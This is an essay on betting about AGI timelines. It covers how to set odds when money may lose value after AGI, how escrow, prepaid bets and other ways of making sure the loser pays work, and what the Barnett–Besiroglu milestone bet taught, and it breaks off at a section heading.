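In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok added that betting taxes bullshit and so reduces its supply, because people who may have to bet on a claim think harder and speak more precisely. He thought even small bets had this effect, though he cited no particular study. Caplan wants betting to separate thinkers who "humble themselves before the facts" from those who exaggerate and then claim that events have proved them right. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he promises never to shame an opponent who loses, because "a betting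 loser has far more honor" than people who only talk.

When the growth bet appeared in August 2026, Tabarrok recalled his old line but wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, "I don't think either side is BSing." He saw a genuine and important disagreement, and said he would side with Moll. If he is right that neither side is bluffing, the bet is useful to everyone else for its precise terms and the record it leaves.

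The same is probably true of most disagreements about AGI. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on the blog, thinks that how people spend their money and time reveals more about their beliefs than small bets do. By that standard, someone who has left a good job to work on AI risk has staked far more than $1,000 on short timelines.

### Objections and replies

Cowen also fears that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan answers in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax would fall only on people who think out loud and then won't back down when given constructive criticism. That is a reasonable answer for someone who repeats a forecast for years, but a poor one for someone who publishes a rough model of AI progress to find its flaws.

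You also can't tell from a bet why each side holds its view. Some readers complained that Barnett and Besiroglu had given no reasons for expecting slow progress. Barnett replied that they had intended "a bet, and only a bet", and that few people would offer bets if they had to spend hours writing out their arguments first. He was right about the effort, but a few lines can be enough. When Caplan announced his growth bet, he included a short account of each side's reasoning, so readers in 2043 will be able to judge the reasons as well as the result. Barnett expected the AI workforce to grow very quickly because software is cheap to copy, while Caplan expected bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth, especially political ones such as the decade it can take to get building permits.

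The size of the stakes also matters. A reader of Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) told Caplan that his wagers were "a pittance" compared with his salary. A professor on $250,000 a year earns $1,000 in about one working day. Defenders of small bets reply that bettors also stake their pride. Cowen agrees, but concludes that small bets are more like loyalty to a sports team than evidence of what people believe. For someone whose reputation depends on forecasting, though, losing publicly may hurt more than losing $1,000. Such a person can make a bet more convincing by announcing it widely than by doubling the stake.

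Even a large stake can mislead others about what a bettor believes, because the odds people accept also depend on what else they own. Tabarrok recalls that the economist Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought Smith was an idiot to offer the bet. Smith had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. But Tabarrok argues that most bets are too unusual for anyone to offset in this way.

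With AI, however, a bettor's job and shares can have a similar effect by accident. Suppose an engineer at an AI company will be worth $300,000 if AGI arrives by the deadline and $100,000 if it doesn't. In a standard model of risk aversion, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so a dollar is worth three times as much to her if AGI doesn't arrive. She thinks the chance of AGI is 50%, but she will bet on it only if she can win at least three times what she risks, as someone who thought the chance was 25% normally would. She might even risk $200 to win $100 by betting against AGI, as a kind of insurance. A smaller stake makes the loss less frightening but doesn't remove this distortion, so bettors who want to show what they believe should also disclose their financial interests in AI.

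Bets about catastrophe are also biased against the people who expect one. One critic of the 2022 offer wrote that people with long timelines can show off their virtue by betting "from a calm, unbothered position", while those raising the alarm sound desperate. People who expect a disaster also want to spend their money on preventing it, and winnings are no use to them if the disaster kills them. Barnett denied that he was trying to look calm and superior, and the events he and Besiroglu had chosen fell well short of AGI. Another commenter pointed to a bet on the end of the world between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which Caplan paid up front. These replies show that the two sides can sometimes find acceptable terms, but they don't justify drawing strong conclusions from a refusal to bet.

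Caplan complained in a tweet, reprinted by Econlib (2013), that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth", but people who are right turn down bets too. Suppose 90% of people who exaggerate their forecasts would refuse a bet, and 80% of sincere people would too. A refusal is then only 1.1 times as probable from an exaggerator as from a sincere forecaster. This number is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if one view is right as it is if the other is. A ratio of 1.1 should hardly change anyone's mind. An acceptance is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2 in favor of sincerity. Famous people have a further reason to refuse, since strangers constantly challenge them. In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado imagines that Cowen finds this exhausting.

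A public bet might also make people slower to change their minds, because they would have to admit defeat publicly. But Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett also wrote that the bet had been a bad one for someone with medium or long timelines. Still, people who volunteer for public bets may be unusually willing to admit mistakes. Other bettors could agree at the start to publish a new probability every year, so that changing their minds becomes routine.

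### Does money make forecasts more accurate?

If people forecast much better when they have money at stake, a bet might be worth making despite these problems. The evidence is mixed. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites where people traded on American football games. On both, a contract paid 100 if a team won and nothing if it lost, so its price served as a probability. Traders on TradeSports risked real money, while those on NewsFutures used play money, although the traders with the most play money could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

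Over 208 football games in the autumn of 2003, traders gave the losing team an average probability of 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspect that real money has two effects that cancel out. It gives traders more reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to rich people, who may owe their wealth to luck, whereas play-money traders can get rich only by forecasting well. The football results may also make play money look better than it is, because anyone can look up the bookmakers' odds.

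Outside sport, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found real-money markets significantly more accurate than play-money ones. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) reports no significant difference in forecasts of box-office results, but it covers only 19 films, too few to detect any but a large effect. Wolk and Peeters, in *Incentives in prediction markets*, found that real-money and play-money prices often did not move together during the 2008 US election. Money may therefore change how traders respond to news, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

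The amount of money at stake could matter too. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Four betting markets with no cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

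Crane and Strumpf argue that traders who care about profit set accurate prices if they can bet enough. On Kalshi, the exchange that supplied much of their data, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to how their neighbors voted.

But the presidential scores all depend on a single result, Donald Trump's victory. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, and one of 59% about 0.17. The markets therefore scored better by giving Trump slightly more than an even chance, while the models gave him an even one. In 24 thinly traded House races, one of the poll-based models beat Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

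In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the same campaign, and their results suggest the opposite about caps. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), they found that Kalshi did better than chance in 78% of its markets and Polymarket, the largest exchange, in 67%, while PredictIt did better than both despite its cap. The exchanges differ in too many other ways for either comparison to show what a cap does.

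People can also forecast carefully without trading. In a prediction poll, each person states a probability and later receives a score for accuracy. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to markets or polls, forecast 261 world events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the polls were more accurate than the markets when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions.

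Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, later compared markets and team polls on 136 questions. They tested each method with both ordinary forecasters and a much smaller elite group, most of whom had finished in the top 2% in earlier seasons. Markets and polls were statistically tied, but the elite groups were about 21% more accurate than the ordinary ones. The markets used play money, so the result can't show how real money would have affected accuracy. It does suggest that a forecaster's record is a better guide to accuracy than whether the forecaster trades or states a number.

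### From 82 days to seven years

The median question in that tournament lasted 82 days. A seven-year bet lasts about 31 times as long and lacks much of what helped the forecasters. They answered dozens of questions a year, saw their scores, and produced enough results for the researchers to identify the best of them. Hardly anyone has a comparable record of forecasting AI seven years ahead, and a single bet isn't enough to establish one.

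Money is also a weaker incentive when the payment is years away. Kalshi's election markets were open for only a month before the vote, yet 63% of the money came in during the last five days. If a market on AGI by 2033 followed the same pattern, it would be thinly traded for most of its life, and Kalshi did worst in thinly traded markets. Polls did well early on in long questions, which suggests that scored probabilities might hold up better, but extending that finding from months to years is guesswork. A private bet also lacks a market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know. Bettors therefore have little reason to expect that a stake will make their forecasts for 2033 more accurate.

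### Who would change their mind?

Before agreeing to a bet, both sides should write down who would change their mind, and about what, after each possible result. One result may be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose Yarrow Bouchard, who puts the probability of AGI within seven years at 0.1%, bets against a reader who puts it at 50%. If AGI arrives by the deadline, the reader will have given that outcome 500 times the probability that Bouchard did, and an onlooker should move a long way toward the reader's view. If AGI doesn't arrive, Bouchard will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the reader 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 2. After seven years, an onlooker who had trusted them equally would favor Bouchard's view by only about two to one. If the reader had instead put the probability of AGI at 90%, the ratio would be about 10.

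A bet's value also depends on which beliefs its result would change. Barnett lost his bet, but in a comment under the original offer he had written that he saw "a huge gap" between AI doing well on a few benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. Losing could therefore teach him that AI improves quickly on benchmarks without changing most of his view of AGI. He and his opponents could have found this out beforehand by asking what he would conclude if he lost.

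A useful answer states whose belief would change, and their probability before and after the result. Someone who expects AGI soon might write, "If there is no AGI by January 2033, I will lower my probability of AGI by 2040 from 80% to 50%." The skeptic should write a matching sentence for the opposite result, and so can any onlooker they hope to influence. If nobody can fill in the numbers, or the two numbers are nearly the same, the bet may still be fun or make somebody money, but it won't settle the disagreement.

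## Setting the odds and arranging payment

The simplest way to calculate betting odds leaves out what winnings will be worth after AGI and whether the loser will pay. Both change the odds the two sides should accept.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Let *u* be the value to the forecaster of a dollar after AGI, relative to a dollar in a world without AGI. In the standard model of risk aversion, *u* is 0.1 if she expects AGI to make her ten times richer, and 2 if she expects AGI to take her job and halve her wealth. If she expects AGI to kill everyone, *u* is 0.

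Daniel Kokotajlo arrived at a value near 0 for a different reason. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a "point of no return", after which nobody could do much about how AI turns out. He expected to get by fine personally even then, but he wanted money to influence the outcome, so winnings that arrived too late for that were worth roughly nothing to him.

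Most people should average over several possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a 30% chance of killing her, a 50% chance of making her ten times richer and a 20% chance of halving her wealth. Her *u* is 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.45. The chance of ending up poorer contributes 0.4 of that, so a forecaster who considers only death or riches will set *u* too low.

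### The odds for an ordinary bet

In an ordinary bet, nobody pays until the end. Let *p* be the forecaster's probability of AGI by the deadline, *W* the amount she wins if it arrives and *L* the amount she loses if it doesn't.

1. Her expected winnings, adjusted for what a dollar will be worth, are *p* × *u* × *W*.
2. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*, because she pays only in a world without AGI, where a dollar has its full value.
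3. She gains on average if *W* / *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *u*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, she needs odds better than 0.5 / 0.05, or 10:1. The table shows her break-even odds for other values.

| Her probability of AGI | *u* = 1 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.1 | *u* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11:1 | 0.22:1 | 1.1:1 | 11:1 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 2:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 |
| 25% | 3:1 | 6:1 | 30:1 | 300:1 |
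| 10% | 9:1 | 18:1 | 90:1 | 900:1 |

A skeptic who puts the chance of AGI at 0.1%, as Yarrow Bouchard does, can offer up to 999:1, so he has something to gain in every cell of the table. If he also thinks a dollar will be worth a tenth as much after AGI, losing will hurt him less, and he can offer up to 9,990:1. A 2% risk of a wrong verdict matters more, because it cuts his limit from 999:1 to about 47:1. That is still more than enough for a forecaster who needs 10:1. At 20:1, she could stake $100 against his $2,000. He would expect to gain about $98, and her expected gain would be worth $50 to her.

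If *u* is 0, no odds make the bet worthwhile, because any winnings multiplied by zero are zero. A forecaster in that position should refuse every ordinary bet on AGI, however sure she is.

The forecaster who needs 10:1 odds has a break-even probability of 1/11, or about 9%, although she puts the actual probability at 50%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make the same kind of adjustment for financial markets, weighting the probability of each outcome by how much people would value extra money if it happened.

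### What escrow costs

The obvious way to protect against a loser who won't pay is escrow, in which a third party holds both stakes until the bet is settled. But money in escrow can't earn a return elsewhere. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) reports that global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, a dollar grows to 1.05⁷ ≈ $1.407 in seven years.

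Suppose the escrow account only keeps up with inflation, both sides could earn 5% elsewhere, and the account pays out at the end of the seventh year. The forecaster still has *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1. The skeptic still puts the probability of AGI at 0.1%, and a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not AGI arrives.

For the forecaster:

1. If she doesn't bet, her stake grows to 1.407*L* whether or not AGI arrives. A dollar at the end is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 to her on average, so this is worth 0.774*L*.
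2. If she bets, she receives *L* + *W* if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. This is worth 0.05 × (*L* + *W*).
3. Betting is better if *L* + *W* is more than 0.774*L* / 0.05, or 15.5*L*. She therefore needs odds of at least 14.5:1.

For the skeptic:

1. If he doesn't bet, his stake grows to 1.407*W*.
2. If he bets, he receives *L* + *W* with a probability of 0.999.
3. Betting is better if 0.999 × (*L* + *W*) is more than 1.407*W*, which means that *W* / *L* must be less than 0.999 / 0.408. He can offer at most 2.45:1.

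She needs 14.5:1 and he can offer at most 2.45:1, so they can't agree on a bet, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 500. To match a $1,000 stake at 14.5:1, he would have to lock up $14,500 and give up about $5,900 in returns for the chance to win $1,000. Even if he were certain that AGI would not arrive, he could offer only 2.46:1.

With these probabilities, an escrow account that earns no interest allows a bet only if the forecaster's *u* is at least about 0.69. It is better to invest the stakes. If the account earns the same 5% that both sides could get elsewhere, the cost of waiting cancels out and the range is again 10:1 to 999:1. A return of 3.7% a year is just enough for a bet at about 11:1. Bettors who want escrow should agree on where to invest the money before they negotiate the odds.

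### Paying the forecaster first

In a prepaid bet, the skeptic pays the forecaster at the start, and she repays him with a premium if the event hasn't happened by the deadline. She gets the money while it is still useful to her, so the bet can work even if she expects to be dead by the deadline.

The best-known example is the bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Caplan (2017) describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses AGI to destroy the world, though he probably couldn't collect. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir has inherited more than $200 from him, and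 the two men can choose another inflation index if the official one becomes unreliable.

Doubling in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan sees the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below that. If he could earn 5% elsewhere, his $100 would grow to $189, so the bet is worth more to him only if he is at least 94% sure of being repaid the $200.

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, took a much more expensive version of the bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. That is a real return of about 21% a year for a little over three and a half years. At 5%, the $250 would have grown to about $299, so Caplan gains if he is more than 60% sure of repayment. He points out that people who fear AI should find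 his defeat even easier to foresee in 2026 than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

Neither bet tests AGI timelines directly, because Caplan wins both if AGI arrives in 2028 and does no great harm. A prepaid bet on AGI itself could keep the same payments, but its condition would have to change from the end of the world to an event that both sides could recognize.

### When an ordinary loan is better

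Kokotajlo had already taken one prepaid bet when somebody suggested another, in which he would receive $100 immediately and owe $1,000 in 2035 unless AGI had arrived. He replied that an ordinary low-interest loan was strictly better, since he could get the same $100 and pay back about $130. Both give him money early, and if money will be worthless after AGI, he gains nothing from having the debt cancelled then.

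Suppose the forecaster can borrow a dollar from a bank and must repay *b* dollars at the deadline, whether or not AGI has arrived. In a prepaid bet, she repays *r* dollars for each dollar she receives, but only if AGI hasn't arrived.

1. The loan costs her *b* × (1 − *p*) in worlds without AGI, plus *b* × *p* × *u* in worlds with it.
2. The bet costs her *r* × (1 − *p*).
3. The bet is cheaper if *r* is less than *b* × (1 + *pu* / (1 − *p*)).

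If *u* is 0, the condition becomes *r* < *b*, so the bet must have a lower interest rate than the bank loan, whatever the forecaster's probability of AGI. Kokotajlo is therefore right whenever money will be worthless after AGI and a bank will lend at a lower rate than the skeptic. With *p* = 0.5 and his figure of $130, the bet is worth taking for repayments of up to $143 if *u* is 0.1, or $260 if a dollar keeps its full value. A repayment of $1,000 is far too much in either case.

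By the same test, Yudkowsky got a decent loan at 5.5% above inflation and Colbourn got a poor one at 21%.

The repayment must cover the return the skeptic gives up and the risk of default. At 5% a year over seven years, he needs at least $141 back for each $100 if repayment is certain, and $156 if he sees a 10% chance of default. A forecaster who can borrow at the same rate, with *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, will promise at most $155. They can agree only if the skeptic puts the risk of default below about 9%. If *u* is 0, any risk of default rules out a deal.

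The gap closes if the bank charges the forecaster more than the skeptic could earn by investing. At a borrowing rate of 10%, she would promise up to $214 in the bet. Prepaid bets therefore make most sense for people whose friends trust them more than banks do. Someone replying to Kokotajlo explained that such people exist because most lenders will lend only slightly more than the borrower can offer as collateral, as they have little hope of recovering the rest.

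The forecaster also needs a way to repay the money. To be sure of having $500 in January 2030, Colbourn would have to invest about $419 at 5% when he receives Caplan's $250, leaving him $169 less to spend than if he had never bet. Several commenters on an earlier bet of his raised this point, and it applies to anyone who sets the repayment aside. The bet gives the forecaster more to spend before AGI only if she plans to repay from later income, or from something she would have kept anyway, such as a house. But a skeptic has good reason to worry about being repaid by someone who hasn't saved the money.

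### Should people who fear AI borrow heavily?

Caplan responds to people who prefer a loan by arguing that anyone who really expected AI to destroy humanity would obviously run up huge debts to have a good time before the end. He says he has never met an "AI doomer", his term for someone with that expectation, who claimed to be doing this.

Caplan has a point about people who are nearly certain of the date, but most short-timeline forecasters are not. Suppose someone has to spread her money over two periods, earns no interest, and thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving into the second. In the standard model, she should spend two-thirds of the money in the first period, a third more than the half she would spend if she expected to live. That might mean borrowing something, but not ruining herself. If she put her chance of survival at 10%, she should spend 91% in the first period, and Caplan's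 remark would apply to her. Kokotajlo has done a little of what Caplan recommends, by not paying off his family's student loans early and by buying a car on credit when he could have paid cash.

*You can't really bet on doom* gives further reasons for ordinary behavior. Someone who is right about the danger but wrong about the date could run out of money in 2030, two years before the catastrophe. Strange financial choices also make it harder to persuade officials and donors to take a warning seriously. Finally, people who learn that they will soon die of a disease change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. This last point weakens Caplan's inference the most, since nobody doubts that those patients believe the diagnosis.

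*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) studied a group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, and offered its members prizes payable before or after that day. The results suggested that the members sincerely held their extreme belief, and that varying the prizes did not shift it. An experimenter could offer AI forecasters the same kind of choice and would face no risk of default, since the forecasters would have nothing to repay. But the choice would reveal much less about somebody who spreads her probability over thirty years than about somebody who has named a day.

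### How to make sure the loser pays

The cheapest arrangement is a promise to pay, because it locks up no money. The bettors in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* rely on honor and reputation for debts of up to $100,000, and they divided the bet into pairs so that each debt has one named debtor and one named creditor. If a forecaster who needs 10:1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the skeptic won't pay, she needs 10 / 0.8, or 12.5:1. A promise would cost her more than escrow without interest only if she put that chance above 31%. People with public reputations are usually better off relying on honor.

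Relying on honor works less well when the debtor expects the world to end. In the discussion of Colbourn's earlier bet, one commenter argued that it would be irrational for such a person to protect a reputation that might last only a few more years, especially if spending the money could help prevent the disaster. Colbourn answered that the willingness to damage shared trust for short-term gain had created the danger. His answer suggests that he would pay, but a skeptic betting with a stranger would have no such evidence.

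Collateral reduces the need for trust. One reader would have considered betting up to $10,000 with Colbourn if an asset such as a building secured the debt, and Colbourn was willing to go as high as $250,000. But somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Another reader suggested writing the bet as a loan secured by a mortgage, then noted that the high implied interest might break the rules on lending. A contract run by software on a blockchain could hold cryptocurrency as security, but Colbourn would have to lock up far more than he owed because cryptocurrencies can lose much of their value quickly.

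A gift may be easier to enforce than a wager. *Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) describes a $5,000 donation to PauseAI US by bruce, a forum user. Colbourn promised to give bruce $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. The payments amount to a real return of about 20% a year. The template does not guarantee that a court would enforce the promise. Splitting the repayment helps in another way, because if Colbourn missed the first payment, bruce would find out eighteen months before the larger one was due.

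Someone both sides trust can hold the stakes without charging much. The holder should invest the money, for the reasons given above, and the bettors should decide in advance what happens if the holder dies or the investment loses value.

Strangers who barely trust each other can use Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs. Both sides must pay the same amount, at least $200 each. The winner's chosen charity receives both stakes and half of the investment growth, while the foundation keeps the other half, according to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019). There is also a $50 fee, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* notes. In return, the foundation reviews the terms and settles disputes. *Long Term Bets* calculates that after thirty years the foundation's half of the growth would be 41% of the final sum.

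The share is smaller over seven years. If each side pays $1,000 and the fund earns 5%, the $2,000 grows by $814 and the winner's charity receives $2,407. If a bettor instead invested her $1,000 for the charity, it would receive $1,407. If we ignore the fee and inflation, she needs to be at least 58% sure of winning for the bet to be the better way to give. If she is betting on AGI and thinks a dollar will do only a tenth as much good for her charity afterward, she must put the chance of AGI at about 93%. Long Bets therefore works well for skeptics, but very few people with short timelines should want to bet against them there.

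In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu proposes a way to pay bettors before AGI arrives. The bettors agree on a long-term bet and return to it after a few years. Each then tells an intermediary their current probability, and the intermediary announces both at the same time. Either bettor may then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two numbers has moved from the probability they originally agreed on. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet offer included an option to run it as a series of two-year contracts of this kind.

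Suppose the total stake is $1,000 and the bettors agree on 25%, so the forecaster risks $250 and the skeptic $750. Two years later, the forecaster reports 60% and the skeptic 10%. The average is now 35%, up 10 points, so the skeptic pays the forecaster 10% of $1,000, or $100, and they can end the bet. The forecaster gets this money while it still has its full value, whereas an ordinary bet on AGI would pay her only after AGI arrives.

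The starting probability has to be close to the average of the two sides' beliefs. If a forecaster at 50% and a skeptic at 0.1% agreed to start at 10%, the average would already be 25%, and the forecaster could collect $150 without anyone changing their mind. One reader of Besiroglu's proposal raised a similar worry about who pays whom.

Either side could also lie about their probability. If the forecaster overstates hers by 20 percentage points, she raises the average by 10 points and gains $100. Besiroglu's safeguard requires each bettor to accept a follow-up bet at the probability they report. A follow-up bet with a total stake of *S* would cost the forecaster about 0.2 × *S* in expectation, so she would lose money overall by lying if *S* is more than $500, half the original total.

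But the low value of money after AGI is a problem here too. If *u* is 0.1 and the follow-up bet runs until AGI or the deadline, she can safely report at most 9%, the probability at which she would really bet, even if she believes 50%. The bettors can reduce this problem by settling the follow-up bets every two years as well. Another reader doubted that the two sides would move closer on a question that nobody can test for years. If neither changes their mind, neither pays the other and they have to wait after all.

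Some forecasters would prefer something other than money. Kokotajlo wanted knowledge and help, so he proposed a trade to capable people with longer timelines. They would act as if his timelines were correct for five years, and afterwards he would act as if theirs were. This is a prepaid bet in which the skeptic provides work instead of money, and Kokotajlo gets what he needs while it can still matter. But it is hard to check whether someone is acting on a belief they don't hold, and redirecting one's work for five years is a much larger commitment than $1,000. Asking for someone's attention is a smaller request. In a related discussion, a researcher set a maximum price of $4,000 for a few hours spent on the question, then offered to have at least part of the conversation for free.

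| Way to pay | Risk of default | What it locks up | Effect on the incentive to bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honor | Low between public figures, high between strangers | Nothing | Keeps a wide range of odds open |
| Collateral | Low if a court will enforce it | A house or other asset | Makes large prepaid bets safer, but is too much trouble for small ones |
| Trusted third person | Depends on the person | Both stakes | Can rule out a bet unless the stakes are invested |
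| Long Bets | Very low | Both stakes and half the growth | Favors the skeptic, since the odds must be even |
| Repeated two-year contracts | Low for each payment | Little or nothing | Pays before AGI, but rewards strategic reports |
| Work or attention | Hard to check | Time | Suits people who need help more than money |

### The €10,000 bet between Grilo and Colbourn

Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund focused mainly on AI safety, but he came to think he could do more good by helping animals. In 2024 he looked for someone worried enough about AI to make a bet that could increase his donations to animal causes. Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

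Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted by the US consumer price index, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. The debt depends only on that condition, so they didn't need to define AGI or decide what would count as a death caused by AI.

Colbourn would have preferred a five-year term but accepted a shorter one so that the bet could go ahead. Grilo may name an organization to receive the money directly, which would avoid losing 10% of it to tax. If he dies first, the money goes to the last organization he named. He also looked, without success, for a Dutch donor who could make the original gift and claim tax relief on it, since PauseAI has a Dutch legal entity. The two men signed only informally.

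To account for the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay, Grilo compared the bet with a stock fund returning 5% a year. Over 3.67 years, the fund would turn €10,000 into about €12,000, so to match it he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised €20,000. After Colbourn shared some information with him, he expected 90%, a return of about 17% a year after inflation. Most of that return would compensate him for the risk of not being paid.

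Several readers thought Colbourn had made a mistake. One said he could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% interest, which might rise above 15%. He also thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as money given in 2028. This was a good reason to want the money early, but a loan would also have provided it early, and even at 15% would have been cheaper than the bet, whose rate was about 21% after inflation.

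Colbourn mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, which a private loan wouldn't have done. A critic objected that bets become harder to interpret when someone accepts bad financial terms for the publicity. Grilo's terms suggest that Colbourn was sincere, but they aren't a reliable basis for calculating his probability of doom.

Grilo also turned down a prepaid bet that was closer to a test of AGI. Another forum user asked him for $50,000 upfront and offered to return $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The user had calculated the repayment by applying 4.5% annual interest and adding a premium of one-fifth. If the $50,000 would have earned 4.5% anyway and kept its full value, the user's side of the bet favored anyone who thought the automation had more than about a 17% chance of happening. Grilo answered that $50,000 was a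 large part of his savings, and that he wanted a higher rate because he expected stocks to return around 10%. Smaller stakes and a larger repayment could have met both objections. But Grilo also expected AI to automate most software engineering by 2031 and doubted only that explosive economic growth would follow, so the two largely agreed about the event they had picked.

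## Bets settled by tests and tasks

Two people who have agreed on odds and payment still need an event to bet on. For a bet on what AI can do, they choose a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for AGI. They also write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding who has won.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would be met. Readers could take the other side at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The last column of the table gives the fault Barnett later found in each milestone.

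| Milestone | What had to happen | Fault Barnett found later |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | More than 80% right in every subject | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A huge training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices, to train one model | Another 3.5 years of the existing trend would easily have been enough |
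| MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | More than 90% right without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
| APPS, a programming test | More than 80% of the competition-level problems solved at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A clear ability to win a gold medal | He had relied on someone who may have exaggerated the difficulty |
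| Dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes with an error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of a person's time | None |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives, so the bar was lower than he had meant |

Two readers took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger, who works on AI safety, staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. A third reader offered in a comment to bet and believed for almost a year that he had a bet, but Barnett had never confirmed it.

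That June, Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett, who had relied on other people's descriptions of the test, then downloaded the questions for the first time and found some so simple that existing algebra software could answer them. Much of the jump was due to how little effort anyone had made before, since the old record came from GPT-2, a weak model even then. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one.

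OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett pointed out that the average did not show whether GPT-4 had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he conceded on 16 March because he expected to lose and thought he would probably win only on a technicality if he did win. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if AI progress unexpectedly stalled.

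The early concessions probably prevented an argument on 1 January 2026 over whether a second milestone had been met. The first clearly had been, because AI systems won gold at the IMO in July 2025. Later models also passed 90% on MATH, but the terms excluded any model that had seen the test questions in training, and one reader linked to a 2024 paper that reported significant evidence of this. Another reader was unconvinced, because the paper's evidence came from problems with changed numbers, which can be harder for people too. The training-run milestone would have required an estimate of one model's computing costs.

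Readers had found other loopholes in 2022. A machine might meet the dish-stacking milestone even if it was too big for any kitchen and needed a radio tag on every plate. Only Tesla's own published figures could settle the driving milestone, so a competitor's safer cars would not count. And the dishwashing milestone might go unmet because engineers who could build the robot in a weekend never bothered.

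Barnett's list of errors leaves out the effect of needing only two of the seven milestones. If each had an independent 30% chance of being met by the deadline, the chance of at least two being met would be 1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 67%. Someone who thought each milestone unlikely should therefore still have expected to lose. Progress in one area usually comes with progress in others, which lowers the figure, but it falls to 30% only if the seven milestones are either all met or all missed.

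### Why the offer did not contradict the 30% claim

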